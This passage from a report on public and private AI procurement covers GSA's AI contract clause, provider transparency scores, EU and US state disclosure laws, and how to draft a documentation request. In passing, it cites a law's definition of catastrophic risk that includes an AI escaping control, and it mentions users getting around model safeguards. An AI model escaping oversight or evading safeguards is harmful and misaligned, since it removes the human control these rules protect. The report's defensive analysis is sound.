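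Companies objected to most of this. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) described the clause's priority over commercial terms as a departure from a decade of GSA practice. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of firms that sell to the federal government, warned that needless burdens could drive companies out of the federal market and leave the government "less, not more, secure".

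GSA issued a revision on June 17 as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by August 3. The clause now applied only where an LLM processes government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists GSA's main retreats:

- GSA replaced the ban on foreign AI with a preference for models from US companies.
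- It narrowed its licence to use the system.
- Contractors could keep trade secrets out of the documentation.
- GSA had to give written notice and time to fix a fault before ending a contract for cause.
- It agreed to cap what a contractor would pay towards shutting a system down.

The June draft was stricter in other ways. GSA divided the supply chain into four roles, including developer and integrator, and assigned duties to each (Holland & Knight, 2026). The prime contractor, which deals directly with the government, would have to pass these duties on to its suppliers or obtain an attestation that they had met them (Venable, 2026). It would also have to report any known breach within 72 hours. GSA kept the March draft's requirement of 30 days' written notice before certain changes, such as a switch to another provider's model (Parker Poe, 2026). PilieroMazza judged the revised clause "far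 more detailed and enforceable" than the first for contractors still within its scope.

GSA had received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of how a third party's AI behaves. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to make one for the whole government. Nvidia worried that the duties would reach developers who publish open models and have no dealings with the government. Those developers couldn't sign GSA's terms, so agencies would lose access to their models. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable.

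ACT (2026), a software trade group, wanted GSA to disclose the benchmarks it would use and to replace "material change" with a risk-based test. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that contractors can answer only for matters within their control. It said contractors can't guarantee a model's neutrality or make a commercial provider reveal its intermediate steps in as much detail as GSA wanted.

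GSA released the final text of the clause on September 28 as an addition to memo RGO-2026-01 (GSA, 2026), which it first issued in January to carry out an executive order on simplifying federal purchasing. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. It is a "class deviation", a departure from the normal regulations that remains in effect as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. Contracting officers could use it immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

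| Demand | March draft | Objection | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority over commercial terms | GSA's terms override the seller's | Breaks with commercial practice | Kept |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every company that supplies or runs the AI | Contractors don't control other companies' models, and open-model developers can't sign | Limited to subcontractors that handle government data |
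| Subcontractor attestations | None; the June draft accepted them in place of flow-down | Contractors can answer only for what they control | Kept, with flow-down and records of due diligence |
| Notice of degradation | Within 7 days of identifying it | "Material change" should depend on risk | Kept |
| Testing a successor model | Reasonable effort to give 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor | Contractors don't control other companies' models | Kept, with a looser rule when a third party retires the model |
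| Government benchmarks | Contractor must provide testing tools | GSA should disclose its benchmarks | Right kept; best efforts on tools |
| Decommissioning costs | All reasonable costs after certain terminations | Contractors need time to fix faults before termination | Capped at 25% of the order |
| Political neutrality | Commercial efforts to keep the AI neutral | Too vague to carry out | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |

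### What GSA won

The priority over commercial terms is probably GSA's most valuable win, because other rights depend on it. Without it, a vendor whose click-through terms forbid automated testing could cite them against an agency that tried to run its benchmarks. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) confirms that the final clause prevails over conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms. Large providers' standard terms usually favour the provider, and few private buyers could get this priority from them.

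GSA also kept its right to run automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for government users. Testing the deployed system matters because an intermediary's instructions and filters can change how a model behaves. The tests can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". An agency can therefore, without waiting for documentation from the provider, examine the safety questions that M-26-04 leaves out.

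In March, GSA claimed the right to keep its benchmarks secret. Secrecy keeps providers from training their models to pass the questions, but it also makes a bad result hard for a contractor to dispute. GSA partly addressed that problem in June, when it agreed to share enough information for the contractor to fix faults, as PilieroMazza noted. The contractor originally had to provide tools for testing the live system, but now it need only make its best efforts to do so. An agency that has no test questions of its own will get little from either version of this testing right.

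The successor window, the period in which an agency can try a new model before losing the old one, remained, with the same qualification it had in March. The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to provide the new model and its documentation for 30 days before a major replacement. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) advises private buyers to copy the structure but not to treat it as a guarantee of access. If a third party retires the model, the contractor need only tell the government within five business days of learning this and do its best to provide the successor once it is available.

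The effect of that exception on an agency depends on how much notice the provider gives. Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet on November 30. A contractor that used all five business days to notify the agency would have done so on October 7. That would have left 54 days, enough for a 30-day test of the successor that Anthropic recommended. If a provider gave only three weeks' notice, the agency would not have the full 30 days for testing and would have no remedy against a contractor that had done its best.

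GSA's seven-day notice requirement covers changes that materially increase bias, weaken the model's safeguards, or make it less accurate or capable. The contractor must describe the change, how it evaluated it and the problems it found. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. If a provider updates a model on the first of the month and the contractor notices on the 20th that it gives worse answers, the agency may not hear until the 27th. A contractor that does little testing may never notice the change, and so never have to report it.

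The June draft let GSA suspend use of an LLM until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, but the final text lets it suspend use at any time. The threat of suspension is strong against a vendor that bills by usage, and an agency can carry it out without proving a breach.

### What GSA gave up

GSA dropped the idea of holding one contractor responsible for all its suppliers. The contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause, but it now has to make its best efforts to vet subcontractors, and the clause flows down only to those that handle government data. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

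Assigning the clause's duties to whoever handles agency data makes sense for protecting that data, but much less for obtaining safety documentation. A developer knows how it trained and tested its model whether or not it sees an agency's files. Suppose a cloud company runs a provider's model on its own servers and keeps the agency's data away from the provider. The cloud company takes on the clause's duties, and the provider, which holds nearly all the safety information, may have none. GSA has then left the agency with the difficulty OMB described, because getting that information depends on whether the developer is willing to help.

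The attestations do not fill this gap. A subcontractor attests to its own compliance with the clause, and most of the duties involved concern data handling. Wiley lists attestations, flow-down and documented due diligence as the ways a contractor shows compliance, and none of these requires an outside body to examine the model.

The cost cap also weakens contractors' incentive to comply with the Unbiased AI Principles. Under the March version, a contractor that lost its contract for violating the principles would have paid all the agency's reasonable costs of shutting the system down. The June draft let the contracting officer set a percentage limit, and GSA's final version fixed it at 25% of the affected order. If an agency places a $2 million order and later spends $700,000 removing the system, it can recover at most $500,000. The cap is much more restrictive on heavily discounted orders.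 On a one-dollar OneGov order, the agency could recover at most 25 cents, however much it spent moving its staff to another product.

GSA also settled for less on *intermediate steps*, the searches and actions an AI agent takes before it answers. The March draft called for summaries of these steps, with reasons for each choice of model and direct links to sources. Zava explains that the final clause requires a contractor to supply such summaries only to the extent that the system performs and records the steps. If the system lacks the feature at award, the contractor can promise its best efforts to build it. GSA adds that a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", which an agency should remember if it plans to use these summaries to investigate a mistake.

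GSA made these retreats partly because intermediaries could not do what it asked. Palantir does not control other companies' models, and more leverage over Palantir would not change that. But GSA also had less leverage than the size of the federal budget suggests. Companies can sell to agencies through contracts that GSA does not run, and some warned that they might. Palantir predicted that the clause would "significantly undermine the value of GSA contract vehicles". If vendors left, agencies could follow them, and GSA would lose business without getting its terms.

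The demands GSA kept mostly concern things a contractor can do itself, such as giving notice, opening its system to tests and accepting GSA's terms in place of its own. Where the contractor would have needed another company's help, GSA settled for best efforts or dropped the demand. A private buyer that deals directly with a provider doesn't face this obstacle, so it may be able to get firmer terms on documentation than GSA did, despite spending far less.

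The federal experience is a poor test of whether a very large buyer could obtain an independent safety evaluation, because OMB and GSA never asked for one, even in GSA's wide-ranging March draft. The government spent much of its bargaining effort on data ownership, models' country of origin and political neutrality. A typical evaluation would cost $400,000 on the figures used earlier, a small expense for a provider with the whole federal market at stake.

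### Reactions outside industry

The lawyers and civil liberties groups who commented on the clause cared most about political neutrality. In March, GSA wanted contractors to make commercial efforts to keep AI from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The final text calls for reasonable efforts to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the changes in an interview for Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*. She thought they reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the original requirement was, though GSA could go only so far while the executive order remained in force.

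Tillipman also influenced the clause. At a GSA listening session in July, she proposed protecting records of the government's AI use that reveal how the government works. The final definition of "government usage context" closely resembles her proposal. The definition matters to buyers elsewhere because usage logs can show what an organisation is working on even when they contain none of its documents.

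Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the final clause a significant improvement and a stronger foundation for protecting government data. He still thought an official could use the accuracy wording to "force the hand of a vendor", though he saw less opportunity for this than in earlier drafts. His group had signed a letter with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn that named the Unbiased AI Principles as a key concern.

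Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, supports testing models for bias. She objects that the government also reserves the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", which GSA does not define. An official could decide that a subject was ideological and refuse to work with a company on that basis. She argued that contractors and the educated public should be able to understand what the government requires.

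Her point also applies to safety requirements. A vendor can't show that it meets a standard it can't identify, so a vague demand gives officials discretion without giving them much information. The final clause still lets the government request documents and testing methods tied to the Unbiased AI Principles, but GSA deleted the list of principles from the text, so a contractor has to consult the executive order or M-26-04 to find out what to send.

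Industry groups remained cautious. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies that sell to government, saw many improvements but also several areas that could still keep companies out of the public sector.

### The Pentagon and early use

In October 2026, the Pentagon's principal director for Defense Pricing, Contracting, and Acquisition Policy sent acquisition leaders a memo with guidance to support the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The memo came about seven months after OMB's March 11 deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. M-26-04 covers the military departments but not national security systems, which include intelligence and weapons systems. OMB only encourages agencies to apply it to those systems, so the Pentagon's most dangerous uses of AI can fall outside even these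 modest documentation rules.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), published on October 8, describes a bill that would require the Pentagon to set new reporting rules and write optional guidance for its large AI contractors. The bill concerns commercial frontier models already in use. A reporting duty set by law would not depend on what each contracting officer negotiated.

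GSA's clause is the clearest sign that M-26-04 has affected contracts, because the March draft cited the memorandum's transparency requirements in its request for system cards. The clause's practical effect will take longer to judge, because GSA scheduled its addition to the Multiple Award Schedule for November 6. Agencies can start on their own benchmarks at once, but they can use several of the clause's rights only after events such as a provider retiring a model or a contractor finding that an update has made answers worse.

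## What providers already publish and what the law makes them supply

Before a buyer writes to a provider, it should find out what it can get without bargaining. Asking for a document already on the provider's website wastes a request and shows the account manager that the buyer is unprepared. The buyer lists its questions about the model, searches the provider's published documents for answers, and checks whether a law entitles it to any of the rest. The remaining questions become its list of demands. Each answer should include the exact model version and the date.

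For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) spent weeks gathering what six AI companies had published. They also had an AI agent do the same search. Of the 100 questions asked about each company, the agent missed information the researchers had found on an average of 8, but found more than they had on 13. It did best with facts scattered across many web pages and worst when it had to read a long model card closely. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't. A buyer can therefore use an agent for the first search, but someone who knows the subject has to check the results.

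Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) already provides a report on each of 13 companies, with an answer to every question in the assessment. A buyer can use these reports to learn what a company tends to disclose, but they cover models from mid-2025, so the buyer should also read the documents for the version it plans to buy.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

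The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have run since 2023, is based on the reports. Of its 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it has published enough information.

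The 2025 edition, published that December, appears to be the latest. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, two smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses, followed with 72 and 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

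The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure, because the researchers changed the test. Fifty-five of the indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and some of the rest became stricter. A company could once get a point for a description as vague as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped submitting reports.

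For a buyer, the total score is a poor guide, and the scores by subject are more useful. The total gives a company as much credit for publishing its water use as for publishing its safety test results, and nobody choosing a chatbot for benefit claims would weigh those equally.

### What the largest providers disclose

Wan and colleagues scored five companies on indicators in eight areas, counting everything each company had published, including its system card. The table below gives the share of indicators each company met in each area.

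| Area | Anthropic (Claude 4) | OpenAI (o3) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | IBM (Granite 3.3) | xAI (Grok 3) | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and risk testing | 60% | 60% | 20% | 100% | 0% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 37% |
| Capabilities and their testing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 40% |
| Release and version changes | 75% | 63% | 88% | 100% | 50% | 69% |
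| Monitoring after release | 57% | 71% | 43% | 100% | 0% | 43% |
| Acceptable use policy | 100% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 69% |
| Size and make-up of training data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| Computing power and energy | 0% | 0% | 11% | 100% | 11% | 26% |

Anthropic and OpenAI had middling totals but disclosed a lot about safety. Both published the results of risk tests when they released the model, matched their safeguards to particular risks, and gave evidence of how well the safeguards worked. Of the other 11 companies, only IBM did all three. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed which outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. A buyer of either company's model can therefore start from the public record and ask about its gaps.

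Google did well on release stages and version changes, but it did not meet the standard for publishing risk-test results at release. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model, and they can put it in the system card. For a late-2026 model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, a buyer should therefore find the summary, including how far outside evaluators took part, in either the system card or a separate transparency report. If it is in neither, the buyer should ask about that first.

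xAI shows how little a buyer may have to work with. For Grok 3, the company had published terms of use, a change log, an acceptable use policy and scores on capability tests. It met none of the indicators on risks or safeguards. It had no published rule for how it numbers and retires versions, and no thresholds for when a risk would be too high. A buyer comparing Grok 3 with Claude 4 would have had to request nearly all the safety evidence for one and only parts of it for the other.

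The gap matters when a buyer scores bids, because a provider that publishes more also exposes itself to more criticism. If a buyer marked Claude 4 down for a weakness in its system card but had no such card for Grok 3, it would be rewarding Grok 3's provider for not publishing one.

### Where disclosure is thinnest

Companies disclose least about training data. Eight of the 13 met none of the indicators on its size, languages, subjects and availability to outsiders. Usage data comes next, at 25%, then computing power. Most buyers have more reason to care about where the training data came from than about how much electricity a training run took, since the data's source affects copyright risk and how well the model handles their language or field.

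The copyright risk that keeps providers from disclosing their data is substantial. Anthropic settled one lawsuit for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note. Yet IBM met all 34 indicators on data, computing power and the other inputs, and published the cost of one of its models, about $10 million. So at least a company that sells small models to businesses can disclose this information. A provider that has spent far more on training and faces lawsuits from publishers has more to lose, so a buyer that cites IBM's example to OpenAI probably won't persuade it.

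The second weakness is in the test results. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability scores, but none adequately disclosed *train-test overlap*, the share of test material that was also in the training data. A model trained on the test questions can score well by memorizing the answers. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests. A buyer should therefore use published scores to shortlist models, then run its own tests with questions that have never been online.

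Six of the companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had no published versioning protocol. Their customers may find it hard to tell whether a model has changed or whether the documents still describe the version they are using.

The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. Most providers also keep theirs confidential, though some publish them, according to Neumann, Sargeant and Singh's *Prompt Governance?* (2026). A buyer that obtains one learns what the provider or vendor wants the model to do, but still has to test whether the model does it, because the evidence that models reliably follow such instructions is mixed. Providers can also change the text at short notice.

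### Do business customers get more disclosure?

In 2025, the four companies that sell their models mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) scored 68 on average, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged about 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more disclosure because they take on the model's risks when they build on it. If so, that would be encouraging evidence for using procurement to obtain documentation from providers.

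But the scores show only a correlation, and there are other explanations. All four enterprise-focused companies wrote their own reports for the index, while only two of the seven mixed companies did. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, in part because they put more effort into them. Participation was also partly voluntary. One company refused to take part, saying that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. The gap might have been smaller if the results had included it and others like it. Amazon also scored only 39, below Google and Anthropic, although it has many large business customers.

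The researchers' correspondence with the companies is better evidence that asking helps. After they sent each company its draft scores, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average final score rose by almost 10 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19 points. In some cases the companies only pointed to information the scorers had missed. The researchers weren't buying anything, though they were about to publish a ranking. Some information is missing from public documents mainly because nobody has asked the right person a precise question, which a buyer of any size can do.

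The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, general pressure for transparency brings the big providers up to about the standard of their peers, and a buyer that wants more has to give them another reason to disclose it.

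### The EU's AI Act: documents for firms that build on a model

EU law gives firms that build on a model a right to documents about it, but organisations that only use the finished product don't have that right.

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model (roughly, a foundation model) to make documentation available to "providers of AI systems who intend to integrate" the model into those systems. The documentation must enable those firms to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act, though the developer may still protect trade secrets. The text doesn't mention deployers. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives this text as of July 27, 2026, after the EU's latest round of amendments to the Act.

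If Newport were in the EU, Polimorphic, as the chatbot's provider, could claim the documentation from OpenAI under Article 53. Newport would be a deployer, which the Act defines as someone using an AI system "under its authority", as quoted by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The city could ask Polimorphic for a copy, but Article 53 would give it no claim against OpenAI.

A buyer that builds its own system has a stronger claim to the documents. The Act treats an organisation as a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines putting into service to include supply "for own use". So a bank that connects a model to its own records to make an assistant for staff can probably claim the documents, as can a city that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own name. Article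 53 covers organisations that "intend" to integrate a model, so these buyers can ask before they have chosen one, while the provider could still lose the sale.

An organisation that gains this right by becoming the provider of a system must also follow the Act's rules for such providers, which are heavy if the system does something high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Taking on those duties just to get a document would be foolish. The line between using a system and building one is also unclear, and borderline cases need a lawyer. An organisation that buys ChatGPT accounts and adds a page of house instructions looks like a deployer, while one that adds its own database, interface and name looks like a provider.

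#### What the documentation contains

Annex XII of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lists the minimum contents. The list starts with the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, methods of distribution and how the model works with other hardware and software. A buyer could find much of this on a provider's website.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply, turns the list into a *Model Documentation Form*. Three columns on the form mark which items go to the EU's AI Office, to national authorities, and to "downstream providers", the firms that build on the model.

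| Subject | Firms that build on the model | Regulators only, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Model | General architecture, input and output limits, size within a broad range | Key design choices and the reasons for them |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or restricted uses, suitable kinds of system | None |
| Training data | Type, broad origin, how the developer cleaned and processed it | How the developer obtained it, its scope, checks for bias and illegal content |
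| Training | None | Method, computing power, time and energy |

The form has no field for the results of safety tests or other evaluations, so it is closer to a product data sheet than to a system card. A firm that relied on it alone could learn that a model accepts images and was trained partly on web pages, but not how often it gives dangerous medical advice. Article 53(1)(a) does require developers to record evaluation results in their technical documentation, but they only have to give that documentation to the AI Office and national authorities, on request.

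Signatories to the Code must publish contact details for requests, so a vendor can no longer plausibly say that it doesn't know whom to ask. They must also supply further information that a downstream firm needs to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its own system, normally within 14 days. For example, a vendor building a benefits chatbot could argue that it needs test results on benefits questions in Spanish. The provider would have to reply, even if only to say that it has no such results or that they are trade secrets.

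The law already makes developers record their evaluation results in a file for the regulator. This also helps buyers who have to bargain, because they can ask for an extract from that file, under a confidentiality agreement, instead of a new report.

Recipients of the form have to keep its contents confidential, so Polimorphic could not forward OpenAI's form to a city without permission. The buyer needs the provider's permission as well as the vendor's cooperation, and should raise this with the vendor before signing.

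#### Who has to comply

Seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the whole Code by late 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. xAI had signed part of it. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed. Non-signatories that sell in the EU must still follow Article 53. However, the 14-day deadline comes from the Code, so a vendor building on a non-signatory's model can't cite that deadline.

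Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk. Like every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market, they must still publish a summary of the training data. This summary is the only Article 53 document that a company is entitled to read if it only deploys the model, and companies have disclosed less about training data than about any other subject.

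The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and penalties followed a year later, so the 2025 index came too early to measure their effect. Wan and colleagues thought training data was the area most likely to improve.

### California and New York: publication for everyone

The two main US state laws instead make developers publish documents on the web. Newport can read them as easily as a bank can, and neither needs to be a customer.

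California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It covers developers of "frontier" models, which take an enormous amount of computing power to train. The main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

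The text in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires two public documents:

- **A safety framework.** A large developer must describe how it decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about it, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
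- **A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model.** Every frontier developer must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators.

A developer may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. A buyer can use that description to ask for the missing part in confidence. Large developers also must not make materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty for violations (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025), so a published framework carries more weight than a sales presentation.

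Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final version as closer to California's law than the original was. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires almost the same framework and transparency report as California's law from developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

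New York's law creates an office, within the state's financial regulator, that can consider further publication requirements. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, mostly about their ownership and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed, so from 2027 a buyer can check whether a provider accepts that the law applies to it.

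Both laws leave out most of what an ordinary buyer worries about. New York's law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A chatbot that gives thousands of residents the wrong tax deadline would not meet this definition. A developer could comply fully without publishing anything about accuracy, bias or performance in Spanish.

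Neither law requires an outside evaluation. A developer has to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it could lawfully report that none did.

Incident records are mostly closed to buyers too. In New York, developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028 the office will publish anonymised totals, which won't help a buyer judge a particular provider. Only the state can enforce the RAISE Act, so a buyer can't sue under it if a report is missing.

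Smaller models fall outside both laws. A buyer of IBM's Granite 3.3 gets a great deal of information because IBM chooses to publish it.

The federal government may try to remove these laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that on December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't override a state law without action by Congress or a court, and New York completed its act three months after the order. The codified text in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) still carried the January 2027 date when the site checked it in June. A buyer that depends on these reports should still save copies now and ask for future ones in its contract, so that it keeps the right to them if the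 laws no longer apply.

### What is left to ask for

The table sorts the main documents by how a buyer can get them. The entries describe the large providers, so buyers should check each one against their own provider and model.

| Document | Status | Who can get it, and the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use, acceptable use policy, change log | Public | Anyone |
| System card or model card | Public | Anyone, but the safety content varies widely |
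| Safety framework | Public and owed by law | Anyone; California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Public and owed by law | Anyone, with redactions; frontier models from large developers only |
| Summary of training data | Public and owed by law | Anyone; models on the EU market |
| Documentation under Annex XII | Owed by law | Firms building AI systems in the EU; a deployer needs its vendor's help and the provider's permission |
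| Further answers about capabilities and limitations | Owed by law to some, on request for others | EU firms building on a Code signatory's model, normally within 14 days; others have to bargain |
| Existing tests of accuracy, bias or particular languages | Available on request | Any buyer with enough leverage, usually in confidence, if the provider has run them |
| Security audit report | Available on request | Usually customers who sign a confidentiality agreement |
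| System prompt | Usually unavailable | Some providers publish it; a vendor may share its own |
| Full technical documentation, with evaluation results | Unavailable | EU regulators on request; a buyer can try for an extract |
| Train-test overlap | Unavailable | None of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed it adequately |
| Detailed account of training data | Usually unavailable | IBM is the main exception |
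| Reports of critical safety incidents | Unavailable | State authorities; New York will publish anonymised totals from 2028 |

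## Writing the documentation request

A buyer that has read the public documents will usually still have more questions than a provider is willing to answer. It can shorten the list by keeping only the questions for which a plausible answer would change whether it approves the product, restricts it to some uses, approves it and monitors a known weakness, or rejects it.

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers nurses' questions about its adult medication protocols. A software vendor builds the assistant on a foundation model, and nurses will ask it roughly 1,000 questions a week.

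TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* advises the buyer to write a document of its own before asking the vendor for anything. In as little as half a page, the hospital would set out the task, who will use the assistant, who could be hurt, how nurses find the information now, which decisions staff must keep and which uses the hospital forbids. Without this document, a vendor can give an impressive demonstration of something the hospital doesn't need.

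Next, the hospital imagines the best and worst answers it could realistically get to each question it might ask. If it would do the same thing either way, it drops the question. It drops the question about the energy used in training, for example, but keeps the one about the error rate on blood thinners, because a bad figure would make it exclude those drugs. Tests of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon would not change how nurses use the assistant. But the hospital should still ask about them if its board will buy only from providers that publish such tests, because a missing report would then mean rejection.

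Before it sends the request, the hospital should also decide what answer it will accept, because staff who like a product may otherwise talk themselves into a lower standard. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) similarly ask AI developers to state which scores would count as worrying and whether they chose those scores before running the test.

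A short list can leave out a problem that nobody at the hospital thought of. TAIRC warns that a low-risk purchase justifies less evidence of each type, but not skipping a type. An open question about known failures is the easiest way to guard against such omissions.

### The nine fields

For most purchases, nine fields cover what could change the decision. The answers below are invented for the hospital.

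| Field | An answer the hospital can use | An answer to send back |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and configuration record | The exact model version, the vendor's instructions, filters, search settings and connected tools, all dated | "Powered by the latest AI" |
| Intended and excluded uses | Adult protocols only; no children's doses; staff only | "Suitable for healthcare" |
| Capability results | 950 of 1,000 pharmacist-written questions correct, with a score for each drug group | "95% accurate" |
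| Safety results | 2 harmful answers in 1,500, judged by two pharmacists using the attached rules | "Passed rigorous safety testing" |
| Known failures | Often misses the second part of a two-part question | "AI can make mistakes" |
| Safeguards and their failure rates | Blocked 470 of 500 forbidden questions and wrongly blocked 12 of 1,000 permitted ones | "Industry-leading guardrails" |
| Changes since the last version | New model on October 1; score on blood thinners fell from 94% to 89% | "Improvements and bug fixes" |
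| Incidents | Two in 12 months, with the date, effect, cause and repair of each | "No material incidents" |
| Outside testers | Who tested which version, who paid, who chose the questions, and the report | "Independently validated" |

The *configuration record* comes first because every other answer depends on it. It is a dated list of the exact model version, system instructions, filters and connected tools that a document or test covers. If the vendor tested accuracy in June and changed the system instructions in September, the June score is for a different product, even if the name and the model are the same.

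The number of safety tests matters even when none of them fail. As a rule of thumb, if a system has no failures in *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). A vendor that found no harmful answers in 100 tests has ruled out only rates above 3%, and 3% would mean 30 harmful answers a week at this hospital. To rule out rates above 5 in 1,000, the vendor needs about 600 tests without a failure. The rule also assumes that the test questions resemble what nurses ask.

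The provider should also state which safeguards were switched on for each safety score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a provider can make a model look less dangerous by reporting only tests with the safeguards active, since users may later find a way around them. The hospital should ask for scores both with and without safeguards. If the model alone answers 40% of forbidden questions and the filtered product answers 6%, the hospital is relying heavily on the filter and needs to know when it is down.

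Model cards are often weak on known failures. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the cards concentrate on model details, training data and intended use, with notable gaps on limitations and evaluation. "None known" is an acceptable answer only if the vendor explains how it looked for failures. Rudzicz's university lecture on procurement, *Responsible AI by Design* (2025), includes a sample card with a useful entry. The card is for a fictional vendor's system that sorts residents' requests for a city, and it warns that the system does worse on messages of fewer than ten words that raise several issues.

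Even a well-completed card needs careful reading. Rudzicz's fictional vendor sets a minimum score of 0.78 for every group of residents and reports 0.80 overall. The score for seniors is 0.76, below the minimum, and the card contains no comment on the shortfall.

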